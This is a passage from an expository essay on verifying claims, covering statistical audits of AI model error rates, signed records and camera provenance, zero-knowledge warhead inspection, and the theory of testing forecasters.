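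With 2,500 questions, the rate in the sample is typically within about 0.8 percentage points of the true rate. If the owner misstates the rate in the sample by two points, at least 2% of its verdicts are false, and 50 checks find a false verdict with probability 64%. These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates. To keep both kinds of error at or below one in three, the constants in the paper's proof require about 50,000 questions and, in this simple version, about 360 checks.

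A longer conversation can reduce how much the owner has to send, but no protocol can reduce the 2,500 questions to a lower order of magnitude. By the two-worlds argument, only the auditor's own sample can distinguish a lying owner whose true rate is 25% from an honest one whose rate is 21%, and doing so takes on the order of 1/g² draws, even if judging the answers takes no effort.

The limit doesn't apply to rates near 0% or 100%. The claim that the chatbot never gives dangerous advice is like the claim that no account is overdrawn. If more than 2% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, the auditor will probably find one by checking 55 random answers, without the owner's help.

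The method works for any claim about how often something happens, and for averages of scores. An auditor can also compare error rates between two groups by verifying two rates for each group: the share of the population that belongs to it, and the share that both belongs to it and receives a wrong answer. Small groups require larger samples. If a group makes up 5% of patients and the auditor can't sample it directly, the auditor has to draw about 50,000 patients to find 2,500 members.

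### Artificial test cases

The auditor needs far fewer test cases if a program generates each one from a number, called a seed. Both parties can run the program with any seed they choose.

The auditor can then send a formula for the seeds instead of 2,500 cases. If seeds run from 0 to 96 (a real generator would have far more), the formula could be 10j + 4 modulo 97, which gives 14, 24 and 34 for j = 1, 2 and 3. The protocol requires only that each seed be uniformly random and that any two be independent, which holds if the auditor chooses the two coefficients, here 10 and 4, at random. The owner generates and evaluates all 2,500 cases, while the auditor generates and evaluates only the 50 it checks.

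This saving requires query access. The auditor has this access for the generator, but would have it for real patients only with a complete register of them.

Several auditors can use the same evaluation. Couteau and colleagues suggest fixing the model and the evaluation rules first, then taking the seeds from a future public event, such as a lottery draw. The owner evaluates the resulting cases once, and each auditor checks its own random selection of them. With the constants in their proof, a set of cases large enough for 100 different claims is less than three times the size needed for one.

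However, the proof applies only to the generator's cases. If the total variation distance between these and real cases is at most 0.01, no overall rate can differ by more than one percentage point. But if the whole difference falls within a group that makes up 5% of patients, the error rate for that group can be off by 20 percentage points. The protocol doesn't test how realistic the generator is, and testing this may take a large sample of real cases, which would undo much of the auditor's saving.

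### When the graders disagree

In step 4 of the audit, the auditor rejects if one of its experts disagrees with one of the owner's. This is too strict for questions on which honest experts differ. Couteau and colleagues therefore also consider two sets of graders who score each answer between 0 and 1. For a fraction ρ of answers their scores can differ by any amount, and for the rest they differ by at most γ. The average difference is then at most

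κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

With ρ = 0.02 and γ = 0.05, κ is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069. The protocol works only if the gap g is greater than 2κ, which is 0.138.

The factor of two arises because disagreement between graders can make a true claim look worse and a false claim look better. Suppose the owner claims an average score of 0.800 and the auditor's graders give an average of 0.731. The claim may be exactly right, with the auditor's graders 0.069 stricter than the owner's. But the auditor would also get 0.731 if the owner's graders had really given an average of 0.662 and the auditor's graders were 0.069 more lenient.

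When g is large enough, the auditor tolerates some mismatches. For each answer it checks, it records a mismatch with a probability equal to the difference between the two scores, such as 0.05 for scores of 0.80 and 0.75. It rejects if the share of mismatches exceeds g/2. With g = 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. An honest owner then produces mismatches at a rate of at most about 0.069, and a false claim at a rate of at least about 0.131.

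The cost rises steeply as g approaches 0.138. The figures below are orders of magnitude for the same two sets of graders.

| Gap g | Cases, 1/(g − 2κ)² | Answers the auditor grades, g/(g − 2κ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 38 | 11 |
| 0.20 | 260 | 52 |
| 0.15 | 6,900 | 1,040 |

A variant that ignores differences of up to 0.05 reduces the last figure to about 220, but it still requires g to exceed 0.138. An audit this coarse can't reliably distinguish an average of 0.80 from one of 0.67, even though the graders nearly agree on 98% of the answers. The protocol certifies the average according to the owner's graders and assumes the limits on disagreement hold. If the owner hires graders more lenient than those limits allow, a certified average may mean little to anyone else.

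### What the auditor takes for granted

The verifier in these protocols can catch a lying prover, but it can't detect that its own data are unrepresentative. The guarantees assume that both parties draw from the same distribution, and the user needs that distribution to match the one on which she will use the model. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of city patients and 30% of rural ones. An auditor whose sample is 90% urban will correctly confirm an error rate of 12%, but if half of the model's future patients are rural, its error rate will be 20%. If only the model owner's data come from a different population, the auditor may reject an honest claim, but it won't be misled about its own population.

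The auditor also has to draw fresh, independent records. Suppose its 2,500 records describe 50 visits by each of 50 patients, and the model is either right about all of a patient's visits or wrong about all of them. The sample is then only as informative as 50 independent records. When the true error rate is 20%, the typical error of the estimate is 5.7 percentage points instead of 0.8.

Wrong labels can make a good model look worse than a bad one. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a model with a true error rate of 10% appears to have a 14% error rate. The problem is worse if the model has learned the same mistakes. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 5% of patients, and their diagnoses are used both to train the model and to test it. A model that copies the doctors perfectly will have a measured error rate of zero, while a model that is always right will have one of 5%. The owner and the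 auditor would agree on every verdict, so the protocol would not detect the problem.

The owner must also finalise the model before the auditor draws its sample. Otherwise the model may have been trained on the test questions (contamination). If a model answers 70% of new questions correctly but has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it scores 79%. Choosing among models after seeing the test also inflates the score. If an owner tries 20 equally good models on the same 2,500 questions and submits the best, its score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, assuming that the models make unrelated errors. Couteau and colleagues cite reports of owners who overfitted their models to a biased evaluation distribution. An owner can commit to a model by publishing its hash before the draw, but the auditor still needs new questions because the hash doesn't show whether old ones were in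 the training data.

Finally, the distribution has to stay the same after the audit. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, and half of the people in the audit are sick. Then 90% of those it flags are sick. If a clinic later uses it to screen a population in which 1% are sick, only 8% of those it flags will be sick, even though the model's error rate is still 10%. An auditor can repeat the audit from time to time, but each repetition takes about 2,500 new cases and only shows how the model performed on the population at that time.

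## Signed records and physical inspection

An auditor can draw new cases from a population, but can check a claim that a lorry crossed a bridge last March only against records, which the prover may have invented. Digital signatures help if an instrument on the bridge signs its records with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the instrument signed a record and that nobody has changed it since.

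Suppose a toll camera signs a record of every vehicle's number plate, weight and time of crossing. A haulier wants to prove that its lorry crossed, without revealing the weight or the exact time. It can prove this statement:

"I know a record r and a signature σ such that σ is valid for r under the camera's public key, and r contains our lorry's number plate and a date in March."

Both parties hold the public key, the number plate and the rule for checking signatures, so this is an ordinary claim about a shared input. The claim needs the words "I know" because a proof that a valid signature merely exists would not show that the camera made the record. In the usual schemes, a valid signature exists for every possible record, including records the camera never made, but only the holder of the secret key can find it.

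Getting from this statement to a claim about the lorry takes up to three further assumptions:

- The key is secret, so only the camera can sign with it.
- The instrument measures correctly. The camera reads plates accurately, its clock is right, and nobody has put the plate on another lorry.
- The prover has left out no relevant records.

One record is enough to show that the lorry crossed, so the last assumption doesn't matter here. It would matter if the haulier claimed that the lorry never weighed more than 40 tonnes on the bridge, because the haulier could withhold the one record that refutes this.

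A haulier whose lorry stayed at home cannot produce such a record without the computing power to forge a signature or a way to trick the camera into signing a false record.

### Answers that need no second question

If a random oracle doesn't sign its answers, a verifier checking whether an even number of a million answers are yes has to ask about a third of the questions itself, because the prover could have flipped any one answer. If the oracle signs each question together with its answer, the prover can't flip an answer without forging a signature. It can prove that it knows validly signed answers to all million questions and that an even number of them are yes. Checking a signature takes only the public key, so the claim no longer involves the oracle, and the verifier doesn't have to ask it anything. But the oracle must give only one answer to each question, or the prover could collect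 both answers and choose between them.

In *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*, Chiesa and Tromer (2010) use a signed oracle to build short proofs about earlier proofs. In their example, Alice does a long computation to find y = F(x) and publishes y with a proof. A week later, Bob computes z = G(y) and wants to prove that z = G(F(x)) without repeating Alice's work, so his proof must show that he checked hers. The known short non-interactive proofs rely on a random oracle, which the verifier has to consult. But the methods behind them don't work for computations that consult an oracle, so Bob can't use them to prove that he checked Alice's proof.

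Chiesa and Tromer solve this with a device that signs random numbers.

1. The prover sends the device its next message, x.
2. The device picks a random string r, signs x and r together, and returns r with the signature.
3. The prover uses r as the verifier's challenge and continues.

The signature shows that the device picked r after receiving x, so the prover couldn't have tailored x to the challenge. Anyone can check the signature later without contacting the device. Bob can therefore prove that he checked Alice's proof, and the length of his own proof hardly depends on how much work she did.

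The device could be a smart card, a security chip or an online service, and everyone has to trust whoever made it. Barbara and colleagues consider signed oracles much less efficient and convenient to set up than random oracles.

A human expert could also sign her verdicts. If she signs her approval of each of a contract's 1,000 passages, the prover can prove that she approved them all, which spot checks could not establish. But she has to read every passage, and an AI system that only predicts her verdicts does not have her signatures.

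### The 900 missing readings

Suppose a sensor in a factory's waste pipe signs a reading every hour. The legal limit for a pollutant is 50 milligrams per litre. After 1,000 hours, 100 readings are below the limit and 900 are above it. The factory selects the 100 low ones and proves that it knows 100 different readings, all signed by this sensor and all below 50. The proof is sound, the signatures are genuine and the sensor worked correctly, but the factory exceeded the limit 90% of the time.

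Numbering the readings prevents the factory from leaving out the high ones. The sensor adds a serial number to each reading before signing it, and the factory must prove that it knows a signed reading for every number from 1 to 1,000 and that at most 5% of them exceed the limit. A verifier could also pick a few numbers at random and ask to see those readings. If the factory will show only its 100 low readings, the chance that it can answer five such requests is less than 1 in 100,000.

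The verifier also has to know the number of the sensor's latest reading. If the first 100 readings were low, the factory could present only those and claim that the sensor has made no others. A fixed schedule prevents this, because an hourly sensor should have made 1,000 readings after about six weeks. Alternatively, the verifier can send the sensor a random number and have it sign that number with its current count. The factory can't reuse an old reply because the random number is new.

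Some readings may be missing for innocent reasons, such as a power cut, but the verifier can still count every missing reading as a violation. If 30 readings exceed the limit and 20 are missing, at most 50 of the 1,000 can be violations, so the factory has still proved its 5% claim.

Numbering doesn't stop the factory from running ten sensors and submitting the complete record of whichever one gave the best results. Requiring the factory to commit to one sensor and one period before the first reading would rule this out. Publishing a hash of the readings at the end would be too late, because the factory could drop the bad ones before hashing. Publishing a hash every day would help if the factory learned only later which readings would hurt its case. None of these measures would detect waste discharged through a second pipe with no sensor.

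A similar gap affects proposals for tracking weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with short proofs so that a country can show that its warheads comply with a treaty while keeping sensitive details secret. But a proof about a list of warheads can't reveal any that the country left off.

### Web pages as evidence

Suppose Alice wants to prove to a lender that she has at least £1,000 in the bank. She could record her browser's encrypted connection to the bank's website, but this wouldn't convince the lender. The bank's server uses a signature only at the start of the connection, to prove its identity. It protects the page with a tag that depends on a secret key it shares with Alice's browser. Alice can trust the tag because she knows she didn't write the page, but the lender can't, because Alice has the key and could compute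 a valid tag for a page with a different balance.

The systems DECO and TLSNotary deal with this by splitting the browser's key between Alice and a second party. Together they act as one browser, so the bank doesn't have to change anything. Alice must commit to the page she received before she can learn the rest of the key, so she can't use the full key to forge a different page. She can then prove that the balance on the committed page is at least £1,000 without revealing the exact figure.

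The second party can be the lender or, with TLSNotary, a notary who signs the result for others to check later. Those others have to trust that the notary and Alice didn't collude. In either case, the proof shows only what the bank's server sent in one session. Alice may have borrowed the £1,000 that morning, or she may owe more than that to another bank.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

Some cameras now sign photographs under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Nikon introduced such a service for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). Nikon says the camera can record who took a photo, when, and with which camera, in a form that is difficult to tamper with.

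Nine days later, Nikon suspended the service (PetaPixel, *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). A camera owner, Adam Horshack, had found a flaw in the multiple exposure mode, which merges several shots into one picture. The camera would merge an unsigned image with a new shot and sign the result.

Horshack later used the flaw to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he converted the picture into Nikon's raw file format, inserted it into a file from a second camera without the signing feature, and used the result in a multiple exposure. The camera signed an image that its sensor had never recorded, so the assumption that the instrument measures correctly failed. Horshack did not need to break the signature scheme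 or steal a key.

The repair was also incomplete. The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners synchronised them with Nikon's online service. Nikon then revoked all the certificates it had issued. PetaPixel reported that the available validation tools did not check for revocation by default, so they still accepted Horshack's images and rejected them only when he forced the check.

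Because certificates can be revoked, a verifier needs the photograph, a public key, and an up-to-date list of revoked certificates from a source it trusts. Revocation also means that honest photographers' signed pictures from those weeks no longer count as proof of origin.

Other manufacturers have continued to use the standard. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that use two of its camera models, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It includes trusted timestamps, which can show that a signature existed by a certain date. If someone steals a signing key, a verifier can still accept pictures signed before the theft. Timestamps would not have let verifiers keep accepting the Nikon signatures, because the flaw was present when the service began.

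Even a camera without such flaws will sign a photograph of a screen. Photographers also choose when to press the shutter, so numbering their pictures would not reveal what happened between shots.

### An object that nobody may describe

Nuclear warhead inspectors have the warhead in front of them, but its owner can't let them learn how it is built. Under US–Russian agreements, inspectors could count missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that covers warheads in storage or on their way to be dismantled needs a way to tell real warheads from fakes.

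Inspectors can check each item for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host then knows exactly which fakes would pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston instead compare each item with a template, a warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine. They described this method in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), the forerunner of their 2014 paper in *Nature*.

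For example, Alice has two bags of seven marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the bags hold the same number without revealing what it is.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
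4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets and accepts if the totals are equal.

If the last two buckets started with 4,312 marbles each, Bob finds 4,319 in both and can't tell how many came from the bags. If the bags really hold seven and nine marbles, Alice can prepare a pair of buckets that differ by two, but she avoids detection only if Bob leaves that pair until last, which has a 1 in 10 chance of happening.

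In the warhead protocol, a beam of neutrons passes through the item and hits an array of detectors, leaving bubbles in a gel. The resulting image would reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with the image's negative. Suppose 1,200 bubbles would form in each detector if nothing stood in the beam.

| | Detector behind a thick part | Detector behind a thin part |
|---|---|---|
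| Host's preload | 900 | 400 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 300 | 800 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Added by a fake | 500 | 800 |
| Total for the fake | 1,400 | 1,200 |

A count of 1,200 typically varies by about 35 at random, so an excess of 200 is easy to see. For a genuine warhead, the average count and the random variation are both the same as with nothing in the beam. The inspector could have predicted this result without a measurement, and so learns nothing about the design.

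A dishonest host could preload an array with the negative of a fake. The inspector therefore waits until the arrays are ready, then randomly assigns one to the template and the other to the item under test. A host with one fake and one matching array has a 50% chance of passing a round and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

The 2012 simulations detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium with lead. In 2016, researchers at Princeton tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors. They could easily detect a mirror-image arrangement, an extra steel cube or a missing one. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, because the counts deviated by an amount that would arise by chance in about 1.3% of tests on a genuine item.

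A fake might also have the right shape but contain the wrong isotopes. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system* (2019) addresses this with neutron resonances, energies at which particular isotopes interact strongly with neutrons. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025), Sweany, Marleau and colleagues use neutrons that the object itself emits, so their system needs no beam. They demonstrated it on matching and non-matching objects and proposed procedures for authenticating the equipment.

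### Where the template comes from

Marleau had earlier worked with Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories on a critical review of the protocol, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. The review points out that repeating a test is quick in cryptography but could take tens of minutes to hours with a warhead. If a test fails, an honest host could also give away part of its design by accident. When a genuine warhead stands slightly to one side, the edges of its parts appear in the image, and when the beam never switches on, the detectors show the entire preload.

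Their most serious objection is that the protocol only shows that the items are alike. If the template and all the other items were identical empty containers, the inspector would still see 1,200 bubbles in each detector and every test would pass, so more rounds would not help.

The inspectors could take the template from a deployed missile of their choice, since a country that relies on its missiles for deterrence has good reason to arm them with real warheads. If 5% of the missiles carried fakes, a missile chosen at random would yield a fake template 5% of the time. To make a fake template likely, the country would have to disarm much of its own force.

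The template must then stay under seal or observation from the moment it leaves the missile, including between inspections, because every measurement requires it. Princeton University (2016) listed how to obtain and confirm this warhead among the important unresolved questions.

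## Forecasts: testing a claim against outcomes that occur once

Suppose a forecaster claims to know the law of the weather, meaning the probability of every possible sequence of wet and dry days. The verifier can record the weather for itself, so it needs no signatures or trusted cameras. But it can't rerun a week of weather the way inspectors can remeasure a warhead, and one day's weather is compatible with almost any forecast. If the forecaster gives tomorrow a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, she may still have been right.

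### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for her other forecasts. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Philip Tetlock's results for pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% happened. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, but only 12% happened.

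The calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 60 days, of which 48 are wet, and a 20% chance on 40 days, of which 8 are wet. Her 70% forecasts are off by ten points and her 20% forecasts are exactly right, so her calibration error, averaged over all 100 days, is six points.

A small calibration error does not show much skill. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is far more useful, but has a calibration error of ten points.

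In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated, whatever the weather turns out to be, if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. Without randomness she has no such guarantee, because it could rain whenever she forecast less than 50% and stay dry otherwise, and every forecast would then be off by at least 50 points. Random choices prevent this because the weather can't depend on a random choice she hasn't made yet.

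Hart (2022) writes in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the grounds that its result could not be true. Hart gives a short proof that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected error to 1/N, which is ten percentage points after 1,000 days and one percentage point after a million.

### Every finite test has the same weakness

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that a better test than calibration would not solve the problem. Suppose a test passes or fails a forecaster after a fixed number of days, and anyone who announces the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can randomise her forecasts so that she passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of outcomes.

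For example, a verifier asks for the probabilities of the four possible kinds of weekend. It fails the forecaster if the weekend turns out to be the kind she called least likely, using a fixed order to break ties. The least likely of four possibilities has a probability of at most 1/4, so a true expert passes with probability at least 3/4.

An ignorant forecaster picks one kind of weekend at random, gives it probability 0 and gives each of the others 1/3.

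| Weekend she rules out | Dry, dry | Dry, wet | Wet, dry | Wet, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dry, wet | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Wet, dry | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Wet, wet | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Her chance of passing | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The general proof treats testing as a game. Nature picks the weather, the forecaster picks a law to announce, and she wins if she passes the test. Both may choose at random.

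1. Suppose nature has to reveal its strategy first. The strategy is a lottery over sequences of weather, such as 40% for dry-dry, 30% for dry-wet, 20% for wet-dry and 10% for wet-wet.
2. A lottery over sequences is itself a law. The forecaster announces exactly that law, which is now the truth, so she passes with probability at least 1 − ε. In the example she fails only if the weekend is wet-wet, and passes with probability 90%.
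3. She can therefore reach 1 − ε against any strategy that nature reveals. The minimax theorem says that in a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both can randomise, she does not need to see nature's strategy first. Some single random strategy of hers reaches 1 − ε against everything nature can do.

The basic minimax theorem covers games with finitely many choices, but a forecaster can announce infinitely many laws, so Sandroni uses an extension by Ky Fan. Sandroni's forecaster also announces only one day's probability at a time. The forecaster in the weekend example instead hands over the whole law in advance, which tells the verifier what she would have said on Sunday if Saturday had been different. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, credits Olszewski and Sandroni with showing that finite tests also fail when the forecaster announces the whole law in advance.

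Keeping the test secret does not help. If the verifier draws its test at random from several that all pass true experts, the mixture also passes true experts, so the theorem applies to it too. Shmaya proved in 2008 that no test in a very broad class can both pass true experts and reliably fail ignorant forecasters, even with an infinite record of predictions and outcomes. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes a test that avoids this result by requiring the forecaster to deliver a complete theory before any data arrive, and by using the theory's predictions for weather that never happens. But tests like this have no fixed deadline, and Foster and Vohra note that one of them may take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster.

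### Why the outcomes do not expose the claim

Soundness would require the verifier to reject a forecaster who falsely claims to know the law of the process, but making a test more lenient towards true experts makes it equally lenient towards ignorant forecasters. In the graph protocol, the verifier tosses a secret coin to set the prover's challenge. In forecasting, the verifier cannot set a challenge, and it is the prover who tosses the coins.

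Outcomes can still refute a particular forecast, such as a 90% chance of rain every day in a dry year. But an ignorant forecaster can avoid making forecasts that are likely to fail. A prover who claims to know a secret square root has a harder task, because the verifier can recognise a correct answer but can't confirm from the weather that a probability was correct.

A year of wet and dry days is also only one sample from a distribution over 2^365 (about 10^110) possible years. Even checking that such a distribution is uniform would take about 10^55 independent years. Daily records are much more informative if the verifier can assume that the days resemble one another.

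### Ruling out some laws in advance

The game argument works only if nature's lottery is a law that the forecaster is allowed to announce. Suppose the verifier knows that it rains each day with the same probability p, independently of the other days. The forecaster must state a value for p, and she passes if the share of wet days over 10,000 days is within one percentage point of the value she stated.

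A forecaster who knows p passes with probability at least 95%. If p is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, every number of wet days from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely, so a forecaster who does not know p passes about 2% of the time, whichever value she names. Therefore, for any strategy she uses, there is some p for which she passes at most about 2% of the time. She cannot announce the uniform distribution itself, because it is not a constant chance of rain and the verifier would reject it.

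Pomatto works out which classes of laws a verifier can test. Roughly, some weighted average of the laws in the class must have a total variation distance close to 1 from every law in the class. The verifier can compare the forecaster with an imaginary rival who announces that average. The forecaster passes if she gave the observed weather a higher probability than the rival did. If 70 of the first 100 days are wet, a forecaster who named 70% gave this record about nine times the rival's probability, while one who named 50% gave it about 1/430 of the rival's probability.

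This method also works for laws in which each day's weather depends only on the day before. But Pomatto shows that a verifier cannot test the class of all laws within a fixed distance of some baseline, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Adding lotteries over constant chances to the class in the rain example would also let the ignorant forecaster pass, because she could then announce the lottery. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) proves this for finite tests that use only the forecasts she makes along the way.

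Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the forecaster to name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. They allow only laws that she could learn from data and that eventually leave her with little more to learn about the distant future. A forecaster who knows the law can work out a suitable date, but for any way an ignorant forecaster might choose one, there are laws in the class under which she will probably fail.

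All these tests depend on the verifier being right about the class. If the climate has seasons, the constant-chance test rejects a forecaster who knows them perfectly. Stewart lets the verifier use its own prior beliefs about which laws are likely. This generally makes effective testing possible, but the verifier must accept a small chance, judged by those beliefs, of failing a true expert.

### Forecasts that are hard to compute

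The minimax theorem shows that the forecaster has a winning strategy, but she may be unable to compute it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed a quick test that exploits this limit. The verifier reads wet and dry days as ones and zeros, which might encode a number followed by its prime factors, such as 1,591 followed by 43 and 37. The verifier fails the forecaster only if the factors are correct and she gave them a probability below ε once the number was known.

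A true expert fails with probability below ε, because if she gives the factors a probability below ε, they appear with that probability. An ignorant forecaster must be able to pass on every sequence, including one that encodes a number with hundreds of digits and its factors. To pass on that sequence, she must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then find them by drawing candidates at random from her forecasts and checking each by multiplication. With ε at 5%, 90 draws would succeed with 99% probability. She would therefore have solved a problem for which nobody knows a practical method.

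In the 2006 version of the paper, Fortnow and Vohra also describe a test in which the outcomes encode an interactive proof, made up of the prover's messages and the verifier's random challenges. The test fails a forecaster if the verifier would accept the proof and the forecaster treated the challenges as unpredictable but gave the prover's messages a very low probability. A forecaster who could pass this test without knowing the probability law that generates the outcomes could act as the prover for every claim that a computer can decide with polynomial memory.

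An ignorant forecaster fails these tests only when the outcomes encode such problems. Ordinary weather will almost never encode the factors of a large number, so in practice nearly every forecaster would pass the factoring test. Fortnow and Vohra suggest that Sandroni's theorem therefore has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. That seems too strong for calibration, since Hart points to simple, explicit procedures that achieve it.

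### Comparing two forecasters

A verifier can do much better with two forecasters, one of whom knows the law. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that a simple test can then identify the informed forecaster in a fixed time, to any desired precision and without prior knowledge of the law.

One such test multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to the weather that occurred. Suppose Alice knows that the chance of rain today is 80%, and Bob says 50%. If it rains, the ratio of Bob's product to Alice's is multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If it stays dry, the ratio is multiplied by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, and it would be 1 whatever Bob forecast. So the chance that his product ever reaches 20 times hers is at most 1 in 20, however he chooses his forecasts. After 30 days like this one, with rain on 24 of them,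 Alice's product would be about 325 times Bob's.

Bob can avoid falling far behind only if his forecasts come close to Alice's. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result as showing that either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the two make similar forecasts. Suppose nature tosses one coin to decide whether a whole month will be wet or dry, and only Alice knows how it landed. Bob says 50% on the first day, then forecasts the first day's weather with certainty for the rest of the month. Alice's product is twice Bob's after the first day and stays twice his all month. The verifier can't be sure who knew about the coin, but from the second day it gets the same forecast from both.

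This example also shows why Sandroni's argument no longer works. If Bob were alone, "a coin decides the whole month" would be a good law to announce. But Alice knows which month the coin selected, so Bob's law is visibly less informative than hers.

As in debate, the guarantee depends on one of the two parties, here a forecaster who knows the law. Foster and Vohra report Olszewski and Sandroni's result that if neither forecaster knows the law, both can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) presents a test of whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the others made a particular forecast. It also presents a variant that several ignorant forecasters cannot all manipulate at once, but this variant fails some true experts.

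### What a score rewards

A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. The logarithmic rule, for instance, gives a penalty of −log₂ q, where q is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. The averages below assume that the true chance of rain is 80%.

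| Forecast of rain | Penalty if wet | Penalty if dry | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.92 |

The rule rewards honest forecasts, but a low penalty may only mean that the weather is easy to predict. In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, a forecaster who says 1% every day has an average penalty of 0.08. Where the true chance of rain is 80% every day, even an expert can't get below 0.72. Foster and Vohra point out that the lowest achievable penalty is the entropy of the true law, so a verifier could use it as a pass mark only if it already knew the entropy.

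Scores work better for comparing forecasters. The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic penalties is the logarithm of the ratio between their products, so it ranks Alice and Bob exactly as the comparative test does.

Even beating a rival's score doesn't prove knowledge of the weather. Suppose a forecaster says 10% before every dry day and 90% before every wet one. His Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.01. A listener who notices the pattern can replace his 10% with 0% and 90% with 100%, and score 0. Hart describes a general version of this method, due to Foster and Hart, which guarantees an improvement equal to the rival's calibration error, measured in squared gaps.

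A verifier can also attach money to the result. Suppose passing the constant-chance test earns £100 and failing it costs £100. A true expert expects to gain at least £90, while an ignorant forecaster loses about £96 on average in her worst case. Pomatto assumes that an ignorant forecaster judges her options by the worst case, so she declines the test. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass mark with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes, so the forecaster's willingness to sign is the evidence of her knowledge. But an ignorant forecaster who is sure that she knows the weather may also sign.
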